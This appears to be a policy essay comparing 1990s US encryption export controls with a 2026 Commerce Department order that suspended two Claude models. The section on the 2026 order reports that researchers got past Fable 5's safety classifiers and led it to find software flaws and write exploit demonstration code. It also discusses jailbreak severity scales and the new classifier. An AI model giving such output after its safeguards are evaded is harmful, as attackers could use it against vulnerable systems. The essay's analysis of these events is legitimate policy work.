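A restriction on the answers would affect users much more directly. EFF argues that activists and ordinary users need access to AI tools to exercise free expression. The three professors agree that the First Amendment protects such tools, but think courts should apply a more lenient test than they would for speech itself. One difficulty with their view is that a rule against answering questions about pathogens singles out a subject, and courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such rules if the answers count as speech. Fletcher left the equivalent question about encryption open.

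The government would have a good case under either test for restricting dangerous instructions. Paradis notes that courts have let the government punish people for distributing instructions for tax evasion, drug manufacture and murder for hire. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court also upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even when the advice concerned peaceful activities. A law against helping someone make a pathogen more transmissible would be easier to defend than any of these restrictions. But a law that made developers block all questions about virology would deprive students, doctors and vaccine researchers of much harmless information, and the government would have trouble showing that such a broad law was necessary.

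### Safeguards for licensing weights

Courts may not decide for years whether model weights are speech. Ben Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections from the start, without waiting for a ruling. This is sensible, because the encryption controls did worst in court on their procedures, and officials can improve licensing procedures without deciding whether weights are speech.

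The current export rules would need considerable changes. Commerce still has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's decisions from the ordinary law on challenging agencies in court, much as earlier laws did in the 1990s. Companies can still bring constitutional claims. An "is informed" letter, such as the June 2026 order that Legion LegalTech has sued over, is even harder to reconcile with *Freedman* because officials don't have to publish their criteria.

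To meet the *Freedman* conditions, Commerce would have to write down which capabilities justify a refusal and decide each case by a fixed date. If it wanted to block a release, it would have to go to court promptly and prove that the release was dangerous. The encryption controls could hardly have worked this way, because thousands of programmers were writing software that might have needed a license, and Clinton's order treated the evidence about foreign products as too secret for court.

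Weights are easier to review in one respect, because only a few organizations release models near the frontier and officials could examine each one. But a judge would have to assess tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and the government would not want to describe those tests in public. Judges already review classified evidence privately in other national security cases, so courts could review these decisions too, under special procedures. The deadline for officials to decide is a greater problem. A thorough laboratory study of whether a model helps novices can take months. If a release could go ahead whenever officials ran out of time, the system would be least reliable for the models that were hardest to judge.

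## Foreign encryption products and the end of the controls

Software companies opposed the encryption controls more on practical than legal grounds. They argued that customers abroad could already get strong encryption elsewhere, so the controls cost American companies sales and did little for American intelligence. Researchers spent much of the 1990s counting foreign products to support this argument, while officials replied that few people used them. In January 2000 the government gave way, without a court forcing it to, and allowed exports of strong encryption in ordinary products. By then the controls had probably slowed the spread of encryption by several years, as officials had intended.

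### Counting foreign products

Trusted Information Systems (TIS), a computer security company in Maryland, began the best-known survey of encryption products in April 1993. Its president, Stephen Walker, presented the first results to a House subcommittee that October, and critics of the controls cited the survey for years. By March 1996, TIS had found 1,181 products worldwide, including American ones.

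*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., June 1999), an update from George Washington University, reported 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries at the end of 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. The researchers posted requests for information to newsgroups and mailing lists that cryptographers read, checked trade magazines and buyers' guides, and found most of the new products with web search engines.

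The 1999 count built on the TIS database, and some of the same people worked on both, so it does not independently confirm the earlier counts. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the work.

The total also doesn't measure strength. Hoffman and colleagues called a product strong if it used one of five ciphers that allow longer keys than the 56 bits of DES. At least 167 products, about a fifth of the total, met this definition. Of these, 123 offered Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three different keys, and 54 offered IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key. Many of the others still used DES, which American companies could by then export too. The count of 167 was therefore more relevant than the total to the 1999 argument over longer keys.

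Individual companies were better evidence than the totals. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program called WebSecure for export versions of American browsers. It sent the browser's traffic through a separate program that used 128-bit encryption, so customers could keep the American browser and add the protection it lacked. Check Point, an Israeli company, had 23 percent of the world firewall market in 1997 and offered encryption of up to 168 bits. It earned 45 percent of its revenue in the United States.

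The German company Brokat worried an advisory committee to the Commerce Department more than any other company. Founded in 1994, it offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and within four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, but the committee feared that American companies would lose sales of the other software too, because customers would not buy banking software without good encryption. Brokat filed for insolvency in 2001, after the technology boom ended.

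*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 survey during a later dispute over whether companies should have to build in access for the police. It found 865 products in 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44 percent were free. Very few of the products from 1999 were still on the list. The survey found no difference in quality between American and foreign products, but it based this mainly on marketing material, which is weak evidence.

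The examples of products that changed countries are more persuasive. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted phone and messaging services, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free program for encrypting disks, abandoned it the same year, and programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania continued it as three separate projects. A count of foreign products can therefore understate foreign supply, because a new restriction may cause developers to move abroad.

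### The government's reply

The Commerce Department and the NSA published their own market study in January 1996. They found no foreign manufacturer selling general-purpose software with encryption. Most foreign products did a single job, such as encrypting files, whereas most customers wanted encryption built into a browser, an email program or a word processor. Separate security programs were less convenient, so fewer people used them.

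The National Research Council largely accepted this point in its 1996 study of cryptography policy. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and foreign companies had not yet filled the gap that the controls left. The council also noted that TIS had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than 10 percent of the products.

The council read some of the brochures and manuals and found serious faults in the products. One British product accepted a single-character key, which an attacker could guess at once. Another recommended one master key for an entire organization. An Israeli product came with a "super-password" supplied by the seller. The council had no reason to think comparable American products were better on average, so these faults reflected the quality of security products in general more than the skill of foreign engineers.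 Hoffman and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion from products their laboratory had bought or downloaded.

The poor quality of foreign products was only a partial answer to the industry's complaint. According to the government's own study, buyers could not measure the strength of encryption, and a product labeled "DES" might win a sale even if it was less secure than it claimed. When a foreign ministry bought a badly designed local product, the NSA could still read its messages, but the American company had lost the sale.

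Foreign supply also mattered less to the agency than the lists of products implied. The council pointed out that major powers already designed their own ciphers, which no export rule could affect, and that hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download encryption from the internet. In its view, PGP was a security concern because of how many people might come to use it. Two copies abroad posed no plausible threat, but 20 million might. A list of 805 products proved that a determined person could get encryption, but officials were at least as worried about what everyone else would use without thinking about it.

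Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, chaired the 16-member council. The 13 members with security clearances concluded that people could debate the policy sensibly without classified information. Six months later, President Clinton took nearly the opposite view on one important part of the debate, issuing an order that treated the facts about foreign products as too sensitive to argue over in public.

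The National Research Council recommended gradually relaxing the controls but not eliminating them. It wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit DES easily, with periodic increases in the limit. In return, the companies would give the government full technical details of their products in confidence. The council was less concerned about the foreign products of 1996 than about those that might follow if the controls lasted. American companies had to show officials how their products worked when they applied for export licenses, but foreign companies did not. If customers switched to foreign suppliers, the NSA would know less about the encryption it was trying to break.

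### Clipper and key recovery

The Clinton administration hoped to avoid choosing between weak encryption and messages the government couldn't read. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would give telephone users strong encryption while the government kept a copy of the keys. In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin report that Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, recalled Vice President Al Gore saying that every other option required "very difficult compromises".

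The Clipper chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a classified cipher with an 80-bit key. Each chip also had its own permanent key, which the government split into two parts and stored at two different agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with a court order could obtain both parts of the permanent key, combine them, recover the key for the call and listen.

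In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T who later led the work on minimum key lengths, found a way around this. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the data, so a random block had a one in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average, and then use the strong cipher without giving the police a usable key. That was too slow for a phone call but practical for email or stored files.

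Clipper's more basic problem was weak demand. Customers abroad had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys were held by two American agencies, and Americans could legally buy other encryption. The government adopted the standard, but it "found few takers" (Diffie and Landau, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, 2000).

The administration then tried to use exports as an incentive. In 1995 it proposed to let companies export software with 64-bit keys if an approved organization held copies of the keys. The rules that followed Clinton's November 1996 order went further. They let a company export products with keys of any length after a single review if the products supported "key recovery", meaning that someone other than the user could obtain the key when necessary. A company that committed to developing such products could also export 56-bit encryption without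 key recovery until January 1, 1999.

This plan depended on other countries also requiring key recovery. If Germany or Israel did not, a customer could buy a product there with long keys and no access for any government. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) pointed out that the 1997 guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, favored letting users and markets decide. Foreign competitors also began to use the American policy to sell their own products. In 1998 the Commerce Department's advisory committee complained that foreign governments and security companies were telling customers that every American encryption product had a back door. Most had none, but the policy made the claim easy to believe.

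### The retreat from 1998 to 2000

In September 1998, two months after the EFF's machine broke DES, the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. It also allowed stronger encryption for insurers, health organizations and online merchants in about 40 countries. Banks already had similar privileges.

The administration still wanted other countries to restrict longer keys. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to free encryption of up to 56 bits from their common export controls and to set a limit of 64 bits for mass-market products. The 64-bit limit tightened the rules, because the arrangement had previously exempted mass-market software. GILC, a coalition of civil-liberties groups, warned that the agreement might undo some of the recent liberalization.

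Wassenaar left large gaps. Software in the public domain stayed exempt, so members did not have to restrict free programs like PGP. Each government applied the agreement through its own laws. Several countries with encryption industries were not members, including Israel, the eighth-largest source of products in the 1999 survey. The members removed the 64-bit limit for mass-market products in December 2000.

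By then the United States had abandoned its own limit. The White House announced the change on September 16, 1999, and the Commerce Department published the new rule on January 14, 2000. Companies could now export retail encryption products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single technical review. People could post published source code online if they told the government where it was.

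According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the rule replaced most licenses with a review before sale and reports after export, but required licenses for strong encryption going to foreign governments, military organizations and "nations of concern". Industry regarded the rule as a victory, but FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products*, written by lawyers, criticized it for defining even familiar terms such as "publicly available" at great length, and predicted that companies would need legal help just to work out which category a product belonged to.

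Much of this system survives. Companies can now classify most ordinary encryption products themselves, though many have to send Commerce a list of those products once a year. Before exporting more sensitive products, such as high-capacity network equipment, they must submit technical details and usually wait 30 days. They still need a license to sell some of this equipment to governments outside a list of mostly allied countries, and exports to embargoed countries remain largely prohibited. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

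According to the National Research Council, the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let officials monitor and influence what companies were developing. After 2000 officials could do little to delay the spread, but they still learned about many products through the reviews.

### Why the government gave way

Companies, courts, Congress and online commerce all put pressure on the administration in the same few years, so their effects are hard to separate. Jarvis and Martin tried to do so for key escrow, the general name for schemes like Clipper where someone else holds a copy of the key. They considered four explanations: public knowledge of cryptography had spread too far, lawsuits threatened the export rules, Congress would not pass supporting laws, and industry had argued that the policy would limit its growth abroad. In 2021 they interviewed about a dozen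 people who had taken part and concluded that industry's argument was decisive.

The sample is small, and the two researchers acknowledge that former officials may still have secrets to keep or reputations to defend. Their conclusion also applies only to key escrow, which the government abandoned before it dropped the limits on key length. But industry's argument probably explains much of that later decision too, because the government relaxed the rules for commercial customers before everyone else. It started with banks, then added insurers, health organizations and online merchants, which is roughly the order one would expect if officials were responding to the growth of electronic commerce.

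The surveys of foreign products supported the same argument. Hoffman and colleagues presented their findings to Congress on June 10, 1999, three months before the White House announcement. A later George Washington University page about the project, *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, describes the study as "arguably leading to changes" in the rules. The timing suggests the study had some influence but doesn't prove it, because the Ninth Circuit panel had ruled for Bernstein in May and congressional committees were considering bills to loosen the controls.

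The lawsuits probably influenced the form of the new rule more than the decision to relax the controls. Bernstein had won only on source code, whereas Netscape and Microsoft sold object code. If officials had cared only about losing in court, they could have lifted the controls on published source code and kept them on commercial products.

By the summer of 1999, five House committees had reported versions of a bill known as the SAFE Act, and the Senate Commerce Committee had approved a milder bill. Neither went further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees wanted to keep more of the controls than the SAFE Act's sponsors did, so it is not clear which version would have passed. The administration still had good reason to act first, because a law might have removed the reviews and reports, which it could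 keep by writing its own rule.

The intelligence agencies may also have resisted less because they had other ways to collect information. An agency can break into the computer where someone writes a message, or exploit a mistake in the software, without attacking the cipher. In 2013 The New York Times reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had spent billions of dollars since 2000 on getting around encryption, partly by secretly weakening products and standards. Because this spending came after the controls ended, it does not prove that officials agreed to end them because they already had other methods.

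After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some politicians called for new restrictions on encryption, but the government did not restore the old controls, as Diffie and Landau noted in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*. It would probably have tried harder to restore them if the NSA had still considered them essential.

### Did the controls fail?

Many people now regard the controls as an obvious failure. *Regulating Contested Reality*, an essay on their history in Technology's Stories, is subtitled "The Failure of US Encryption Regulations." That judgment would be right if the government had been trying to keep foreigners from ever getting strong encryption. Published ciphers were available throughout the 1990s, PGP spread around the world within months, and companies in many countries eventually sold good products.

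But officials had a more modest aim, which the National Research Council described as delay. Senior intelligence officials told the council that they expected to lose some of their ability to intercept communications in the long run. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* also describes the government's motive as delay. The FBI thought the policy had worked even inside the United States, and told the council that the rules had quite possibly reduced sales of encryption products there and slowed their spread.

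Netscape's browser gives a rough idea of the length of the delay. Americans could buy a version with 128-bit encryption from April 1995. Most customers abroad had to wait almost five years longer, until January 2000, for a version that used such strong encryption with every website. Some got it sooner through approved banks or programs such as WebSecure.

Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, called them "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of cryptography at home as well as abroad. They also explained why a control with many gaps can still help an intelligence agency. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select or discard each message. If few people use encryption, an encrypted message stands out, and the agency can record it for closer study. If everyone uses it, the agency cannot store every encrypted message or easily pick out the interesting ones. A control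 that affected only ordinary users could therefore make it easier to find the minority who had strong encryption.

It is much harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Encryption was also rare in the United States, where anyone could legally use it, but the controls may have contributed to that too, because they weakened the software that Americans used. The council thought the controls and a lack of concern about security were most likely both responsible. Diffie and Landau named two other obstacles: encryption was difficult to build into communication systems, and it required a large initial investment that brought little benefit until nearly everyone had encryption.

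Events after 2000 also suggest that the controls were only part of the reason ordinary web traffic went unencrypted. The controls probably delayed strong encryption in browsers by most of five years. After that, websites could use it everywhere, but most still did not encrypt ordinary pages. According to Mozilla's figures, encrypted pages did not make up half of those Firefox users loaded until early 2017.

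### What a delay is worth

A control prevents a capability if the people a government is worried about never get it, and delays it if they get it later. With a delay, the government has to decide whether the extra time justifies the drawbacks. Some controls do both. A major power had its own ciphers in the 1990s and wasn't delayed, while a small company in Brazil might have waited years for a secure browser. The average delay can therefore be long even when the most dangerous users haven't had to wait.

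Suppose a control delays something for three years and nobody makes use of the time. The public gets three years of benefit and three years of harm, so the control is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds the harm in a typical year. Extending the control to six years would not improve that balance and might well worsen it, because foreign competitors would have longer to establish themselves.

Each year of delay was valuable to the NSA because the agency could keep reading messages that it would otherwise have lost. It is impossible to judge from public evidence whether this benefit outweighed the harm, since nobody outside the government knows how useful the intelligence was or precisely how much business American companies lost because of the controls. The harm also continued after the benefit had ended, because weak settings left in web software still endangered users 15 years later.

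Controls that delay the spread of a technology are easier to justify if someone uses the time to make the eventual loss of control less harmful. The National Research Council wanted the remaining controls to "buy time" for the security agencies to adjust, and to let the government see the effects of each relaxation before deciding on the next. For the NSA, adjusting meant developing other ways to collect intelligence. The agency's later spending suggests that it did so, though much of that work weakened products and created new risks for the people who relied on them.

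Delaying the spread of a capability that could help someone kill large numbers of people has less value unless others use the time to prepare. The delay avoids the risk while it lasts, but if nobody has prepared, the danger once the capability spreads is as great as it would have been without the control. Public-health agencies would need to spend the time on better vaccines, detection or protective equipment. This applies to AI now because models that anyone can download still trail the best closed ones, though Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, judge that the gap in hacking ability is narrowing. A government that restricts the closed models should therefore say what it expects people to finish before the gap closes.

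## The June 2026 export order on two Claude models

In June 2026 the United States used export law to restrict access to AI models for the first time. The order covered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both closed models. Anthropic took them offline within hours, and the Commerce Department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was legal. Officials were worried about hacking, but a government could use the same law against a closed model that it thought too capable in biology.

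### Shutdown and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safety classifiers blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon soon reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

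At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license to send either model abroad or to give any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, access to it, even inside the United States. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which summarized a Bloomberg report on the letter.

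Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a computer is, but a German engineer and an American colleague in the same California office may share one. The company therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed available.

Two weeks later, Lutnick partly relented. In a June 26 letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he let a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license, and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept Fable 5 under the order. On June 30 he ended the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

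### The government's reasons and the settlement

The June 12 letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. Reuters saw a copy and reported on it in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published by iTnews. David Sacks, a former chief White House adviser on AI, gave a more specific account. He said that the Amazon researchers' method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's.

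In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic denied that the finding was serious. It wrote that the government had offered only verbal evidence and that the flaws in question were minor and already known. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet prevent every narrower jailbreak, so it argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set a transparent process for doing so. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

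It is unclear from the public evidence who was right, because the government never published its assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. Anthropic says the center's researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the case for an emergency order looks weak, though even strong safeguards may not be enough for a sufficiently dangerous model.

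Anthropic has published the fullest account of the settlement. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, to assign technical staff to help officials test them, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. Officials will get computing power for their own tests and see the company's reports on misuse before they are published.

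Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Their draft rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they require from an attacker, and how easily others could find the method. The Amazon finding would probably have scored low on the first criterion, but officials had no agreed scale in June.

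The new classifier made Fable 5 less useful for ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who slipped slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. This safety margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company acknowledged that the model flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often after the settlement.

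### What other models could do

Anthropic gave the tasks in the Amazon report to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code that demonstrated the attack.

Kimi K2.7 is better evidence of foreign availability than most encryption products that researchers counted in the 1990s. Those researchers often had only a brochure, whereas Anthropic ran Kimi on the task that had alarmed officials. Chinese intelligence officers could repeat the demonstration without Fable 5 by running a copy of Kimi on their own computers, where no American company would see what they asked.

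But Anthropic chose the test and had a strong interest in the result. The test also covered only the behavior described in one report. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Kimi K2.7 was not a substitute for it. Officials could reasonably fear that a method that exposed a little of that ability might lead to one that exposed much more.

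Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identified the policy choice behind this disagreement. A government can restrict only models that give adversaries something they cannot get elsewhere, or it can restrict any model with a dangerous ability. The narrower approach avoids pointless controls, but officials have to know what every competing model can do, and they may act too late, since nobody can recall an ability once it has spread. The broader approach is easier to administer but could cover almost every advanced model. Commerce did not say which approach it was taking.

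In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability and whether Commerce had tested all of them against one standard.

### Whether a prompt and an answer are an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, as Mayer Brown explains. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets it require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries. Neither clearly supports a restriction on every foreign national. Commerce could argue that a Russian intelligence officer can open an account under a Canadian name, but it did not make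 that argument in the letter.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises a more basic difficulty, which is that using a model remotely may not count as an export. The letter covered sending the models abroad, but remote users never receive the weights. The letter also covered releasing the models to foreign nationals, under the deemed-export rule. But BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology itself, and that potential access to it is not enough. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code.

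The deemed-export rule also weakens Commerce's case by exempting object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct part of the source code from it. Someone who sends questions to a program on another company's computer has much less to work with than a foreign colleague who receives the whole program as object code.

BIS's earlier opinions on remote use also contradicted the letter, and they were still on its website in June 2026. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the bill as a sign that existing law does not go that far. The bill does not prove this, because legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

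The government has two main answers, the first of which concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. Commerce could therefore argue that access gradually gives away the technology. But releasing object code is not a deemed export just because someone could reconstruct the source code from it, so the possibility of distillation probably does not make every conversation a deemed export. The argument would be stronger against an account sending millions of systematic questions than against an office worker asking for help with a spreadsheet.

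The other answer is based on the model's output. The law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the controls cover some items for carrying out cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user such information, Anthropic would plainly have released it. Rozenshtein considers this a plausible basis for controlling certain kinds of output. Loveless makes a more general case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, pointing out that export controls have always covered intangible technology.

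This second argument is better, but it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Hardly any of Fable 5's answers would contain controlled information, and the letter did not identify which ones might or what items they would help someone build. To justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, so the legal question would depend on the disputed facts about the safeguards.

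The weights themselves fit export law much better. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with them has access to the technology, so restricting foreign engineers would be easier to defend in court. But Rozenshtein noted that this restriction might also have excluded some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

Anthropic could not easily have escaped the order through the exclusion for published material. Harvard Law Review raises that possibility because Fable 5 was so widely available, but Anthropic offered the model only as a service. The public could ask it questions but could not download, copy or pass on the weights, whereas Bernstein wanted to publish his code.

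### The 2025 rule and the dropped lawsuit

Commerce's January 2025 rule on model weights was a more conventional control. It added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the EAR's control list, in a new category, 4E091. The essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the rule left most open AI development outside the controls. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, which gave it an automatic test of availability elsewhere that the June 2026 letter lacked.

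The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, saying it would have stifled innovation. The administration promised a replacement but did not say what form it would take, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted. Even full enforcement would not have given Commerce the power it claimed over Fable 5's users, because the rule controlled model weights and not access to a running model.

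A public rule might have avoided some of these problems. Commerce broadened its definition of export for encryption in a published rule, but in 2026 it made an equally large change in a private letter to one company. Kessler said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export laws. It also compared the model and its answers to the "informational materials" that Congress has protected from economic sanctions. That protection is in a different statute from the one Commerce used, but the argument let the company raise free-speech concerns without asking a judge to decide whether model weights are speech.

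The company dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on either argument. Diana Shutzer, one of the company's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process." The government can avoid a ruling on that question by settling with a developer before a customer's case gets far, much as it issued the 2000 encryption rule before the full rehearing in Bernstein's case.

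### Effects on customers and foreign demand

Fable 5 had been out for only three days when it became unavailable, so it is hard to believe Kohli's (2026) claim, in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, that businesses around the world had built their workflows on it. Most businesses could return to an older Claude model or use a competitor's. In *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, the law firm Steptoe more modestly advised against depending on a single model for anything critical.

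Security teams had more to lose because the order took away a strong tool for finding and repairing software flaws. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who had reviewed the Amazon findings and thought they showed questions that "normal defenders would ask AI." She called the government's response an own goal. Officials seem to have recognized this harm, because when they partially restored access to Mythos 5 on June 26, they started with organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

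Obeying the order as written would have caused further problems. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might require a developer to collect and verify passports from hundreds of millions of people, and an employer to give members of the same team different tools. Users would lose privacy, and a foreign agent with a stolen American identity might still get access.

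Foreign customers also learned that the US government could cut off their access to an American model overnight. Kohli concluded that countries need their own AI. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejected the idea that the United States had aimed a "kill switch" at Europe and thought the order might reflect a real security concern. European users such as a hospital in Lyon would have lost access whatever the reason for the order.

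Several analysts expected Chinese companies to benefit. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the new restrictions on American models could help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing ones. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on relations with Europe, wrote that Chinese competitors were gaining ground and that Europeans were angry. Both judgments are plausible, but neither source gives figures for customers who switched, and an 18-day interruption may have been too short to change many contracts.

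Officials can easily shut off a closed model, which gives foreign customers who fear another order a reason to choose an open-weight one. A company that has downloaded Kimi K2.7, for example, can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides.

### The comparison with the 1990s

Critics soon compared the order to the encryption controls. The EFF did so in June. In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) recalled ordering a CD of the OpenBSD operating system from Sri Lanka about 25 years earlier. It came with a T-shirt printed with encryption source code that a programmer had written in Germany. Weeraman pointed out that the law would have treated the code as a weapon if someone had written it in the United States. He argued that the old controls had restricted only American vendors and their customers abroad, and that Commerce was now applying the same deemed-export doctrine to AI.

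William Reinsch's criticism carries weight because he ran export controls at the Commerce Department in the 1990s. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he listed encryption among the technologies whose buyers turned to other suppliers when American controls were too strict. He wrote that customers find a foreign product better than nothing, even if it is worse than the American one. He thought weak controls would also fail, and he did not conclude that governments should leave AI uncontrolled. He doubted that Anthropic or anyone else could make a permanent technical fix.

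The comparison with encryption controls is strongest on foreign supply. The Commerce Department could not withdraw Kimi K2.7, just as it could not have withdrawn a Swiss cipher. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) also argue that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading, though they think the United States can regulate it at home.

The comparison with encryption is much weaker on enforcement. Nobody could recall PGP, but everyone who used Fable 5 depended on servers that Anthropic could control, so one letter to one company ended access worldwide. Officials could check compliance by trying to use the model. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on digital goods have historically done far worse than controls on physical ones. That record comes largely from goods that people could copy, but customers never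 had a copy of Fable 5.

However, the order was easy to enforce only as a complete shutdown. Commerce wanted to exclude foreigners, and Anthropic could not do that at short notice. The 1996 rule on posting encryption online relied on location, which is much easier to check than nationality, though people could evade that check too. An order based on location would have let most Americans keep using Fable 5, but it would also have let foreign nationals living in the United States use it.

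Switching off a model also doesn't remove information that users already have. Someone who obtained a useful answer on June 10 still had it on June 13, and a laboratory that had collected enough answers could have continued training a copy. A developer can't switch off stolen or published weights either. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that, for published weights, any useful export control has to work at some other chokepoint.

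### Government review before release

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Companies and officials would then choose trusted partners for early access. The order said it did not authorize a mandatory licensing system.

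OpenAI was the next company affected. It had planned a general release of its GPT-5.6 models, but at the government's request it released them on June 26 only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

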